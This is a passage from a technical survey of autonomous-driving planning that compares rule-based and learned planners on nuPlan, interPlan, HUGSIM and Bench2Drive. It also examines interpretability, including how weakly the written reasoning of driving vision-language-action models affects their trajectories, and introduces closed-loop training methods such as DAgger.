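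PDM-Open, a small network that receives only the lane centreline and the ego vehicle's motion, has the best open-loop score. It cannot react to other cars, and in closed loop its small errors can build up until it leaves the road. The Intelligent Driver Model does well in closed loop but poorly in open loop. It sometimes takes a different lane from the human, which sharply lowers its open-loop score even though it may be driving well.

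PDM-Hybrid, which adds learned corrections to PDM-Closed's trajectory, shows how weakly the open-loop and closed-loop scores are related. The controller in nuPlan uses only the first two seconds of any trajectory, so Dauner and colleagues corrected only the later part. This doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove. When they applied the corrections from the start of the trajectory, the open-loop score rose to 87 but the reactive closed-loop score fell to 58. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which averaged the open-loop and closed-loop scores.

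### Why forecast error is a poor guide

That comparison concerns the accuracy of the ego plan. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) makes a related argument about forecasts of other road users. A model's error on a fixed dataset can mislead because, in use, its forecasts change how the ego vehicle drives, and so how nearby drivers behave. Each model therefore has to predict behaviour that its own forecasts have influenced. The paper uses the term "dynamics gap" for the difference between these conditions and a fixed dataset, where other vehicles' responses are already set.

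It also finds a trade-off between accuracy and computing time. A car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 metres while a model takes half a second to make a forecast, so a faster model can lead to better driving even if its error on the dataset is larger.

### Giving planners perfect forecasts

Distelzweig and colleagues tested the value of prediction by running several planners with the planners' own forecasts, with perfect forecasts and with no forecasts. In log replay, a perfect forecast is the recorded motion. In reactive traffic, the other cars' motion depends on the ego plan, so the team computed the perfect forecast with the same car-following rule that controls the simulated traffic. They could not do this for PDM-Closed because it makes a single forecast before it compares plans.

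They used two sets of scenarios because Val14 consists mostly of basic driving situations, as *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) also notes. The second set, interPlan, has 80 modified nuPlan scenes, ten for each of eight types, including construction zones, crashed cars in the road and pedestrians who step out unexpectedly. Each cell in the table gives the closed-loop scores with the planner's own forecasts, with perfect forecasts and with none.

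| Planner | Val14, log replay | Val14, reactive | interPlan, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 / 93.8 / 41.1 | 92.3 / – / 40.3 | 41.9 / – / 30.6 |
| DTPP | 64.5 / 53.7 / 51.1 | 68.2 / 64.0 / 54.8 | 37.3 / 25.1 / 21.7 |
| GameFormer | 35.0 / 33.9 / 30.2 | 35.0 / 34.8 / 26.7 | 4.1 / 3.3 / 3.3 |
| GameFormer with DIPP's optimiser | 79.8 / 81.0 / 58.1 | 81.0 / 81.2 / 51.1 | 21.3 / 19.0 / 13.2 |
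| DIPP | 73.4 / 74.2 / 49.6 | 77.7 / 79.0 / 56.9 | 21.3 / 12.9 / 13.1 |

Removing the forecasts lowered every closed-loop score. Perfect forecasts raised the Val14 scores by at most 1.4 points and lowered all four interPlan scores. Because interPlan has only 80 scenarios, one scenario can move the average by up to 1.25 points. The small drops for the two GameFormer versions could therefore come from one or two scenarios, but DTPP's drop of 12 points and DIPP's drop of 8 are too large for that.

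The losses without forecasts are harder to interpret. In Distelzweig and colleagues' test, PDM-Closed's score in reactive traffic fell from 92 to 40, but in Dauner and colleagues' own test it fell only to 86. Distelzweig and colleagues replaced all future positions with zeros, which may also have hidden the other vehicles' current positions. A planner that has no forecast but still sees current positions can at least brake for a stopped car. The larger drop may therefore be partly due to the loss of current positions.

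### Why perfect forecasts might not help

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that these planners don't use predictions effectively. That is true of the planners as trained, but it doesn't show that better forecasts have little value for planning.

DTPP's collision with a pedestrian suggested that an accurate forecast may be unfamiliar input to its cost function, which would be a distribution shift inside the planner. The results partly fit this explanation. In log replay, PDM-Closed, which uses a hand-written score, gained a point from perfect forecasts, while DTPP, half of whose cost features are learned, lost the most. On interPlan, however, perfect forecasts improved DTPP's collision and time-to-collision results even though its total score fell, so they helped it avoid other road users and the loss came from other parts of the score.

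DIPP fits this explanation less well, because its collision results on interPlan got worse even though its cost terms are hand-written and its safety weight is fixed. One possible reason is that DIPP's own forecasts can overstate dangers, as with the cyclist, and a perfect forecast would remove the resulting caution.

The team considered a different objection, that perfect forecasts failed because simulated traffic differs from real traffic. They replied that the forecasts didn't help in log replay either, where the future motion is real. This answers that objection well, but it doesn't address the mismatch with the cost function, because real future motion differs just as much from the poor forecasts the cost function was trained on. A fairer test would retrain each planner with true futures before comparing.

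Val14 also leaves little room for better forecasts to improve a planner's score. In *Mosaic*, Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) inspected all 16 at-fault collisions of a planner that predicts constant velocity for every road user. They judged ten unavoidable because the scenario started in or just before a crash or contained phantom objects. In two more, the other car was actually at fault. The remaining four came from the constant-velocity forecast or from noise in the recorded object tracks. Preventing all four would raise the average score over 1,118 scenarios by at most 0.36 points.

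The simulated traffic is another limitation. Cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model keep to their lane centres and never cut in, so a crude forecast is often nearly right. Scores in such traffic probably understate how much a good prediction model would help on real roads.

### More varied candidates

Distelzweig and colleagues argue that planners would gain more from better candidate trajectories. The team's own planner, SPDM, keeps PDM-Closed's 15 candidates and adds others along every lane that leads towards the goal, each with five target speeds. The speed follows a cubic curve,

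$$v(t)=c_0+c_1t+c_2t^2+c_3t^3.$$

Four conditions determine the four coefficients: the current speed, the current acceleration, the target speed at the end of the plan, and zero acceleration at that point. SPDM then simulates and scores the candidates as PDM-Closed does.

| Planner | Candidates | Val14, reactive | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPDM | 15 | 92.3 | 42.0 |
| SPDM | 20 | 92.2 | 49.7 |
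| SPDM | 30 | 91.9 | 59.1 |
| SPDM | 60 | 91.6 | 63.7 |
| PDM-Closed | 60 | 91.3 | 43.0 |

PDM-Closed scored hardly better on interPlan with 60 of its plain candidates than with its usual 15, so the gain came from the variety of candidates rather than their number. However, interPlan's score includes lane changes towards the goal, which disadvantages a planner that never changes lanes. On Val14, where lane changes matter less, extra candidates slightly lowered the score, which is the direction one would expect from model exploitation.

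The team also used PDM-Closed's scoring rule to choose among 15 trajectories from each of several learned planners. With this rule, Diffusion Planner, a diffusion model trained by imitation, scored 91.1 on reactive Val14, whereas Le Large and colleagues list it at 82.4 without the rule. On interPlan, the rule made almost no difference (25.8 against 24.7), presumably because the candidate trajectories did not include the manoeuvres the scenes required.

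All these results rely on a scoring rule that closely resembles nuPlan's own metric, an advantage no planner has on a real road. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) partly tested how much this matters by building 16 planners from textbook methods, with cost functions that do not copy the metric. The best one on nuPlan, which samples smooth trajectories around the route, scored 90.4 on reactive Val14, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed, and 79.3 on Test14-Hard, compared with 75.2. Rule-based planning can therefore do well on nuPlan without a copy of the metric, though Look tuned his cost weights on the official score in 84 training scenarios.

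### Traffic that behaves more like people

Many learned planners score lower in nuPlan's reactive traffic than in log replay. Diffusion Planner, for example, drops from 89.9 to 82.4 on Val14. In *LAP*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2025) attribute the drop to causal confusion. They found that their diffusion planner learned a false link between its own actions and the reactions of surrounding cars, and neglected the route. Their remedy can amplify the route's influence while the car drives. But the setting they found best for most scenarios does not amplify it, so it is doubtful that causal confusion explains much of the drop.

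*nuPlan-R* instead suggests the simulated traffic as the explanation. It replaces the car-following rule with a diffusion model trained on recorded traffic. The model controls the vehicles that interact most with the ego vehicle, selected by distance, relative speed and heading, while the rest replay the log. The vehicles it controls can change lanes, edge around an obstacle or give way at a junction. The table compares closed-loop scores in traffic driven by the car-following rule and by the diffusion model.

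| Planner | Test14-Random, car-following rule | Test14-Random, learned traffic | Test14-Hard, car-following rule | Test14-Hard, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (rule-based) | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
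| RasterModel (learned) | 68.6 | 66.3 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| Recorded human path | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

When the simulated traffic is learned, PDM-Closed goes from 6 points ahead of Diffusion Planner to 8 points behind on Test14-Hard. It passes all the core measures in 47% of scenarios, compared with 65% for Diffusion Planner. However, PDM-Closed still leads on the random scenarios. One learned planner, RasterModel, also does slightly worse in learned traffic on both sets.

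Test14-Hard also favours PDM-Closed's rivals because its designers chose the scenarios in which PDM-Closed did worst, as *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* points out. This selection affects which planner scores highest, but it can't explain why PDM-Closed's score falls when only the traffic changes.

The recorded human path gained the most in the table, at 17 or 18 points. The traffic model is trained on driving logs and some vehicles still replay them, which favors an ego vehicle that drives as the human did. Imitation-trained planners may benefit for the same reason. If a planner drives very differently from the log, the traffic model has to respond to situations that were rare in its training data, so its reactions may be less realistic.

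The drop for PDM-Closed is consistent with constant-velocity forecasts working less well among cars that change lanes. But the benchmark compares complete planners and doesn't vary their forecasts. Running the perfect-forecast experiment in this traffic would better test how much prediction improves planning.

### Planning with an end-to-end model's own forecasts

The nuPlan tests give every planner exact object positions. Look also tested his textbook planners with imperfect perception in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from reconstructed real drives. He replaced only the learned planner in the end-to-end model UniAD. The textbook planners received UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and estimate of the road surface, but no detailed map.

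Nine of the 16 scored higher than UniAD's planner. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. It first searches for a path the car can physically follow around stationary obstacles, then optimises the motion and checks it against the forecast position of each moving vehicle at each moment. The table shows the scores by the type of car the simulator inserted, with the standard error of each gain in brackets.

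| Inserted car | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner | Gain from the textbook planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 45.4 | 26.6 | 18.8 (4.2) |
| Coming towards the ego vehicle | 30.3 | 12.5 | 17.8 (4.1) |
| Driving in the same direction | 54.9 | 44.0 | 10.8 (3.4) |
| No inserted car | 67.4 | 59.3 | 8.1 (3.0) |
| Steering at the ego vehicle | 12.9 | 13.9 | −1.0 (2.8) |

Explicit planning helped most when the other car was standing still, which requires almost no forecasting, or was oncoming and kept to its course, which is easy to predict. When a car steered at the ego vehicle, UniAD's forecasts didn't show it turning, and checking the planned trajectory against them didn't help.

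Because both planners used the same perception, Look could partly separate the causes of crashes. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route, so the learned planner was at fault. In 131, both planners hit a car, and the cause could be the perception, the forecasts or both planners.

Extra caution explains only part of the improvement. The textbook planner started more slowly, but its gain was largest in scenarios where the two planners drove at similar speeds. However, HUGSIM's scores are too generous to planners that swerve around obstacles, because it has no penalty for using the oncoming lane. The planner that did best on HUGSIM was not the one that matched human trajectories best. In Look's open-loop test on nuScenes, the most accurate textbook planner had an average error of 0.74 metres, but it scored only 34.9 on HUGSIM.

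### Adding checks to a frozen planner

Engineers can keep a learned planner and correct its output. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with VAD, an end-to-end model that outputs both an ego trajectory and forecasts of other road users. They kept VAD's weights frozen and trained nothing new.

Their method, CLRE, starts from VAD's three-second trajectory. An optimiser adjusts it from eight different starting points, such as braking, speeding up or moving to one side. Its objective rewards progress along the route and penalises leaving VAD's path or coming close to a predicted road user. CLRE then discards any candidate that would pass within 5 centimetres of another road user's most probable predicted position. The car follows the remaining candidate that scores best on the objective, or the centre of its route if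 none remains.

A final layer limits the speed with a forward radar and doesn't depend on forecasts. The speed $v$ must satisfy

$$vT_r+\frac{v^2}{2a}\le d-d_{\min},$$

where $d$ is the distance to an obstacle that is getting closer, $d_{\min}$ is a 2-metre margin, $T_r$ is a reaction time of 0.4 seconds and $a$ is a braking rate of 4 m/s². For an obstacle 20 metres ahead, the limit is about 10.5 m/s.

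On the 220 Bench2Drive routes in CARLA, CLRE raised VAD's driving score from 42.3 to 55.9 and its success rate from 20.9% to 28.6%. Collisions fell from 117 to 97, although the car drove further. The team removed one part at a time on the first 36 routes to find out which parts mattered.

| Version | Driving score | Route completion (%) | Collisions | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 63.6 | 75.2 | 10 | 3.2 |
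| Without the reward for progress | 53.1 | 57.6 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Without the clearance check | 58.3 | 74.4 | 17 | 5.4 |
| Without the speed limit and braking layer | 61.6 | 75.6 | 16 | 5.0 |

The reward for progress has the largest effect on the score. On one route, VAD never left its starting point, while the corrected version finished. Much of CLRE's improvement therefore comes from getting a stalled car to move, which has little to do with predicting traffic. The clearance check provides the best evidence that prediction helps, since removing it raised collisions from 10 to 17 over almost the same distance. These counts are small and come from 36 routes, and CLRE also uses radar, which plain VAD doesn't.

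The check covers only the most probable future. When the team extended it to every future with a probability of at least 0.1, the share of planning steps with no acceptable candidate rose from 11.2% to 22.6%. Guarding against more futures leaves the car with fewer options, as wider safety margins do in a merge.

The results with other models are preliminary and cover only 11 routes each. Collisions fell from 17 to 9 with UniAD and from 20 to 5 with DriveTransformer, but DriveTransformer's route completion also fell from 85% to 71%. The method is still too slow for real use. It adds 100 milliseconds to VAD's 132 at each step, while the simulator runs 20 steps per simulated second and pauses until each computation finishes.

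### The best current results

Mosaic, a planner by Le Large and colleagues, appears to have the highest published Val14 scores as of October 2026. It runs the PDM-Closed planner alongside FlowDrive*, a learned trajectory generator with a rule-based selection step. Mosaic rejects any proposal that leads to a predicted at-fault collision within two seconds, scores the rest and follows the best one. If it rejects every proposal from both planners, it brakes hard.

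| Planner | Design | Val14, log replay | Val14, reactive | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Learned and rule-based planners with a shared check | 95.6 | 94.2 | 54.1 |
| FlowDrive* | Learned, with rule-based selection | 94.8 | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned by self-play in simulation | – | 93.8 | – |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92.8 | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| SPDM, 60 candidates | Rule-based | 91.5 | 91.6 | 63.7 |
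| CaRL | Learned by reinforcement learning in simulation | 91.3 | 90.6 | – |
| FlowDrive | Learned by imitation | 91.2 | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned by imitation | 89.9 | 82.4 | 24.7 |

Mosaic reduces collisions through its safety check rather than through its choice between planners. PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* each had 25 at-fault collisions with their original safety rules. With Mosaic's stricter check, which works at all speeds and brakes about twice as hard, they had 17 and 15. Choosing between the two planners under this check gave 16, so the combination prevented no further collisions, but it raised the reactive score above that of either planner alone. Without any check, the combination had 40. The check assumes that every road user keeps a constant velocity, so the best result on Val14 relies on a very simple explicit forecast.

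GIGAFLOW, a learned planner with no rule-based step, comes within 0.4 points of Mosaic in reactive traffic, although it trained without recorded driving. Its developers have not released the model, so the result is harder for others to check. Recent imitation-based planners have made smaller gains. *ExecDiffuser* (2026), a diffusion planner, averages 85.6 over six nuPlan settings, compared with 84.5 for PDM-Closed from 2023.

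The highest interPlan score found is SPDM's 63.7. The offline reinforcement learning policy by Selim and colleagues scored 62.7, and if the two teams used the same settings, that gap is smaller than the effect of a single scenario. Mosaic, which switches between PDM-Closed and FlowDrive*, scored 54.1 overall. In scenes with crashed cars blocking the road, it scored 29.8, while both planners scored zero on their own. In construction zones, Mosaic scored 17.9, and neither planner scored above 19.

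## What can be inspected in a planner and in a policy

Supporters of explicit planning cite its interpretability as well as its driving scores. Interpretability can refer to three different abilities. People may be able to see intermediate results, such as the predicted path of an oncoming car or the cost of each candidate trajectory. They may know which of those results caused the action. They may also be able to change the car's behaviour predictably, for example by raising the minimum distance to cyclists so that the car keeps the new distance and otherwise drives as before.

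An engineer sorting through a hundred bad manoeuvres can use the intermediate results as clues about where to look. A crash investigator has to establish the cause, because relying on a plausible display could lead them to blame the wrong component or, if several suppliers built the system, the wrong company. A regulator who orders a correction needs to know that the change will work as the manufacturer promises without making something else worse.

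### Tracing a failure through a planner

In a planner that scores candidates, a bad manoeuvre has few possible causes. Perception may have missed an object, the prediction model may have given a wrong forecast, the candidates may have included no safe option, or the cost function may have ranked a dangerous candidate above a safe one. An engineer can test each possibility by replaying the planning cycle with one quantity changed.

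In the earlier cut-in example, suppose the ego vehicle kept its speed and the neighbouring car cut in. The log shows a predicted cut-in probability of 0.01. The engineer changes it to 0.05 and reruns the planner with everything else unchanged. The planner now brakes, so the low probability caused the original choice. If the log had instead shown a probability of 0.3 and a collision cost of only 9, the expected costs of keeping speed and braking gently would have been 2.7 and 2.9, and the engineer would look at the cost function. The replay doesn't show whether 0.01 was a good estimate, and neither does a single cut-in, because events with a probability of 1% do happen.

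*A Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes the first death attributed to an automated driving system. The perception software in a Tesla misclassified a white trailer as sky, and the error passed down the pipeline until the car crashed. By tracing the error, an engineer can see that the perception software needs work and the planner's cost weights don't. But the trace doesn't explain why the software mistook the trailer for sky.

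Software can do some of this tracing. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) presents a tool that examines a simulated traffic violation, identifies the component at fault and selects one pair of input and output messages for the developer to check. It found the right component and message for all eight real bugs in its benchmark, taking 2 to 17 minutes for each. Eight bugs is a small sample, and a software bug has a definite location. Blame is harder to assign when a violation results from both a slightly wrong forecast and a slightly tolerant cost function.

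Errors passed from one component to the next cause a similar difficulty. *MoDitector* (2025), a testing method, measures the errors of perception, prediction, planning and control separately. Comparing each component's output directly with the true state of the simulation would count inherited errors against the later components, so the method has to allow for them. It evaluates the planner by how close its plan comes to a collision, and the controller by how far the car strays from the plan.

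Some visible errors have no effect on the plan. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) splits a perception error into a part that leaves the planner's comparison of candidate plans unchanged and a part that alters it. If a phantom parked car adds 3 to the cost of every candidate, the planner makes the same choice, but if it adds 3 only to the candidates in the left lane, the planner may choose the right lane instead.

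It is easier to add constraints than to find faults. According to the 2019 survey, engineers can place hard-coded emergency rules on top of a planner without modifying its inner workings. Similarly, the pothole penalty for Deep Imitative Models needed no retraining, though in experiments it also made the car spend more time in the opposite lane.

### Learned cost maps

This kind of tracing is easiest when a person wrote the cost function. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, replaced it with a learned one. Their network takes ten lidar sweeps and a detailed map. For each future time step $t$, it outputs a grid of the surrounding area with a cost $c^t$ in every cell. A trajectory $s$ passes through one cell $s^t$ per time step, and the planner picks

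$$s^{*}=\arg\min_{s}\sum_t c^t(s^t).$$

The planner searches by sampling trajectories that a car could physically drive. Each combines a path with a constant acceleration between −5 and 5 m/s². Half the paths are straight lines, and the rest are circular arcs or clothoids, which are curves that tighten along their length.

Training uses no labeled costs and only pushes the network to give the human's trajectory a lower cost than others. A second training objective makes the same network detect vehicles and forecast their motion. Zeng and colleagues say this makes the network's output interpretable and helps engineers understand failures.

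An engineer can therefore view detections, forecasts and a heat map of costs. The heat map can show that two options had low costs, such as keeping the lane and changing it. However, the forecasts and the costs come from separate branches of the network, which share only its earlier layers. Correcting a forecast by hand wouldn't change the cost map, so the replay test from the cut-in example isn't possible. The network could forecast a cyclist's path correctly and still assign low costs along it.

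The cost values also have no fixed meaning. Adding 50 to every cell at one time step raises every trajectory's total by 50, so the planner's choice doesn't change. A high cost near the kerb could come from a parked car, the edge of the lane or a habit of the recorded drivers. An engineer can still impose a rule by adding a penalty to chosen cells. The learned costs range from −1,000 to 1,000, so the totals of two trajectories can differ by up to 20,000 over ten time steps, and only a penalty above that is certain to outweigh them.

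Target-conditioned planners use the map only to choose a destination. In *Interpretable and Flexible Target-Conditioned Neural Planners For Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Zhao and Zhang (2023) trained a network to give every position near the car a value between 0 and 1. The training target is 1 where the human driver ended up, 0 off the road, low where other vehicles will be, and 0.5 elsewhere. The planner takes the position with the highest value as its goal, and a second, smaller network generates a two-second trajectory to it. The map can show both a turning lane and an overtaking manoeuvre as options. An engineer can rule out a destination on the map by hand, but not a route to it, because the map rates only end points. A path around a pedestrian and a path through the pedestrian get the same value if they end in the same place.

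In *Interpretable Motion Planner for Urban Driving via Hierarchical Imitation Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) use a high-level planner that outputs, for each time step, a map of where an expert would probably be. A second network uses these maps to generate a six-second trajectory. The researchers argue that the maps help explain bad cases and make it easy to intervene with rules, for instance by having a simple rule-based planner use them to score trajectories. However, the second network also receives other features of the scene, so its trajectory doesn't have to follow the maps.

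*Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), a recent design of this kind, learns a cost for each candidate trajectory under each possible future at each moment, and claims to preserve the interpretability of cost-based planning. An engineer could see which future gave a candidate a high cost, and when, but not why the network assigned that cost.

Planners with explicit forecasts have opaque parts too, such as DTPP's learned cost features. The UMBRELLA paper calls its planner interpretable, but the random vector that distinguishes the planner's predicted futures has no assigned meaning. Even where the cost depends on the forecast, displaying the forecast may exaggerate its importance, since several planners drove no better with perfect forecasts than with their own.

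Being able to trace a failure through a system's modules does not make the system safe. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) describes a search for perception errors that make a modular driving system fail in simulation. The search found errors that caused failures even though they scored as benign on common perception metrics. An engineer could trace such a crash to its cause afterwards, but those metrics would not have flagged the error beforehand.

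### Driving models that state their reasons

Vision-language-action models take a different approach to interpretability by writing text about the scene in camera images before they output a trajectory. A typical sentence might be "The car will move right because construction barriers block the left side of the lane."

*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a driving model that first writes a short explanation linking a cause to a driving decision. A second network then generates a trajectory of about six seconds from the text, the images and the car's past motion. NVIDIA argues that people can read the explanation, a separate monitor could check it while the car drives, and training can reward good reasoning directly. For some of the training examples, human annotators marked the relevant objects in the two seconds before a decision and only then watched what the driver did, so that no explanation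 could cite a later event. Language models wrote most of the examples by a similar procedure.

NVIDIA compared the model with one fine-tuned on the same driving without explanations, in 75 difficult closed-loop scenes with replayed traffic. Training on explanations reduced the share of scenes in which the car left the road from 17% to 11%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which is within the margin of error. These results suggest that training on explanations improves driving somewhat, but they don't show that the explanation the model writes controls how the car drives. Writing it takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds that the model needs for each plan.

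NVIDIA also measured how often the explanation matched the trajectory in both steering and speed, using a small version of the model. The consistency score was 0.62 after ordinary training. Reinforcement learning with a reward for good explanations, as graded by another AI model, raised the average grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5 but lowered consistency to 0.53. Adding a second reward, for agreement between text and trajectory, raised consistency to 0.85. This agreement doesn't show that the explanation influenced the driving, since a model can receive the reward by describing what it was going to do anyway.

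### Whether the trajectory follows the stated reasons

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models on about 50,000 nuPlan scenes with written reasoning, and then removed parts of the input or output. The closed-loop score was 92.4 with reasoning, 92.6 without it, and 92.5 without reasoning or cameras. It fell to 79.2 with cameras and reasoning but without the text inputs that give the car's speed, past motion and route.

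They also replaced the stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene, and the score stayed at 92.2. When they mirrored the sideways part of the car's past motion, the planned manoeuvre reversed direction, but in every sample they inspected the text still gave correct reasons for the original manoeuvre. This is the copycat shortcut again, accompanied by an unrelated explanation. The plans covered only three seconds, over which past motion is a good guide, so reasoning had little chance to help.

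Reasoning should matter more in unusual scenes. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) introduces KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of 1,000 such scenes, including road closures, accidents, construction zones and bad weather. A classifier extracts four steering and acceleration actions from a model's text and compares them with the planned trajectory. In tests of ten models, at least one action disagreed with the trajectory in 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model.

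That measure is strict because all four actions must match. Even so, the text from Alpamayo 2, a later NVIDIA model, matched only 56% of its individual actions and misdescribed nearly half. If the four matches were independent, a 56% rate would give full agreement in about 10% of scenarios, not far from the 14% observed.

The table shows the four models built for driving. The planning score runs from 0 for a crash to 10 for a trajectory like the expert's. For the "stated actions" column, the team ignored the model's trajectory and used a simple model of vehicle motion to carry out the actions described in the text.

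| Model | Full agreement (% of scenarios) | Score, own trajectory | Score, stated actions | Score, reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 28.6 | 3.13 | 3.90 | 3.30 |
| OneVL | 39.1 | 3.91 | 4.42 | 3.85 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 15.9 | 4.69 | 4.30 | 4.81 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14.0 | 5.06 | 4.69 | 5.10 |

Removing the reasoning made little difference to any of the models. Raising the randomness of the Alpamayo models' text until it was nonsense changed their plans only moderately. OneVL's text can't influence its plan, because the model derives the trajectory from internal values and a separate decoder produces the text.

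For eight of the ten models, including AutoVLA and OneVL, the stated actions scored higher than the model's own trajectory. The reverse was true for the two Alpamayo models, which were the best planners in the test. Wagner and colleagues conclude that the text is more trustworthy for auditing than people assume. That may be true for a designer, who could make the car carry out the stated actions so that the text causes the driving. But it doesn't help a crash investigator, because a sensible sentence that the car did not act on can't explain the crash.

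The plans in this test were open-loop, and other traffic did not react. The classifier could also have misclassified some of the text, although it recognised 99% of reworded English actions in a separate check.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited a model's text while keeping the images the same. For example, they changed "nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" to "nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side". A model may react to any change of wording, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They also blanked the cameras to see how far the trajectory could move. The table gives the average change in metres on one set of real driving scenes.

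| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

Changing what the text said moved the trajectory at most 19.5% as far as blanking the cameras did. AutoVLA's trajectory changed more when its text was removed than when the text gave the opposite instruction. Removing the text had almost no effect on Alpamayo-1.5, but a false decision shifted its path by about 0.6 metres, so the text can mislead this model even though the model hardly needs it. Manalu and colleagues report that the Alpamayo-R1 they tested had no reinforcement learning stage, whereas Alpamayo-1.5 did. That training may have strengthened the link between text and trajectory, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

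They also checked the unedited text in scenes where it described an upcoming move to the left or right. AutoVLA's trajectory ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about the rate expected by chance. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, because a car that moves slightly right within its lane on a left-hand bend still ends up to the left.

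AutoVLA's results show that a model's text can agree with its trajectory while barely affecting it, so agreement and causal effect need separate tests. The text nearly always named the correct direction, but negating the stated decision moved the trajectory by only a few centimetres. Presumably both follow from the same inputs, such as the driving instruction. A reader who saw only the text and the trajectory would have concluded that the text was the reason for the trajectory.

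### Testing for causes without a display

An engineer can investigate what causes any policy's actions by changing its input, even if the policy displays no forecasts and writes no text. If the car still brakes after the engineer removes a cyclist from the camera images, the cyclist was not the only reason for braking. Manalu and colleagues removed objects mentioned in the models' written reasoning. The new text never mentioned the removed object, but the new trajectory did not always follow the manoeuvre described in that text.

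Such a test takes much more work on camera images than in a planner, where removing an object means deleting one entry from a list. The team had to outline objects in more than 3,200 frames, with software and then by hand. They also had to discard edits that left clues, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights.

Asking another AI model for an explanation takes much less work. *CorrectAD* (2025) gives a vision-language model video of a crash from six viewpoints and the path that an end-to-end model had planned, then asks whether the foreground, the background or the weather caused the crash. The vision-language model has no access to the planner's internals, so it can only suggest a plausible cause. An engineer would still have to change that factor and run the planner again to test that suggestion.

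### Whether displays help people find faults

These experiments test models, so they don't show whether a cost map or a written reason helps a person find a fault. A direct test would give engineers the same set of failures with and without the display, and record how many they diagnose correctly and how long each diagnosis takes. The test should include failures in which the display is misleading, because it could do harm in those cases.

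There is some reason to expect people to miss them. Song and colleagues had human experts review about 5,000 of the written explanations in their training data, and the experts sent back only two. The explanations evidently convinced the experts, but the models trained on them planned just as well without them.

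## Training the policy in closed loop

A learned policy can also become more robust without a planner if its training includes the situations that its own mistakes lead to. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* (Karkus, Igl and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such closed-loop training, presents it as a remedy for policy-induced shift and compounding errors. According to the survey, end-to-end models have made closed-loop training much more complex because the simulator has to render sensor data. Closed-loop training adds no forecast or cost function that engineers can inspect, so they have to judge it by how well the car drives.

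The methods differ in how much of the policy's own driving they use and in what corrects it.

| Method | What goes in | What corrects the policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed recordings | Human drives with artificial errors | A path back to the recorded drive | Engineers have to guess the errors |
| DAgger | The policy's own drives | An expert's action in each state | An expert must label new states |
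| Training on own predictions | Recorded scenes with replayed traffic | The rest of the human's path | Traffic does not respond |
| Adversarial imitation | Human drives and a simulator | A network that tells the policy's driving from human driving | Human-like driving is not always safe |
| Self-play | Maps and a reward | The reward | The policy may not learn human conventions |

### Adding errors to recordings

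Waymo's ChauffeurNet (2018) is the best-known example of the simplest method. Its developers found that plain cloning was inadequate even with 30 million examples, so they moved the car off its recorded path in some examples and gave the network a smooth path back as the target. Some of the altered drives ended in a collision or off the road, which let the team add penalties for both. Selim and colleagues used recovery examples based on the same idea for offline reinforcement learning.

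The policy still never drives during training, so the method works only if the artificial errors resemble the errors the policy actually makes. Examples in which the car starts half a metre too far left at normal speed do little to help a policy that drifts right while going too fast. *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes such data as a partial remedy. Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026), in *Rectify, Don't Regret*, point out that shifting a car can also create states that no real car could reach.

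### DAgger and its guarantee

DAgger gets the errors from the policy itself. It starts with a cloned policy and lets it drive. An expert then gives the action it would have taken in each state the policy reached. These examples join the training set, the policy trains again on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. In symbols, training looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi}}\big[\ell\big(\hat\pi_\theta(s),\pi^{*}(s)\big)\big],$$

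where $d_{\hat\pi}$ is the distribution of states that the policy visits and $\ell$ measures its difference from the expert $\pi^{*}$. Behaviour cloning has the same objective except that the states come from the expert's drives.

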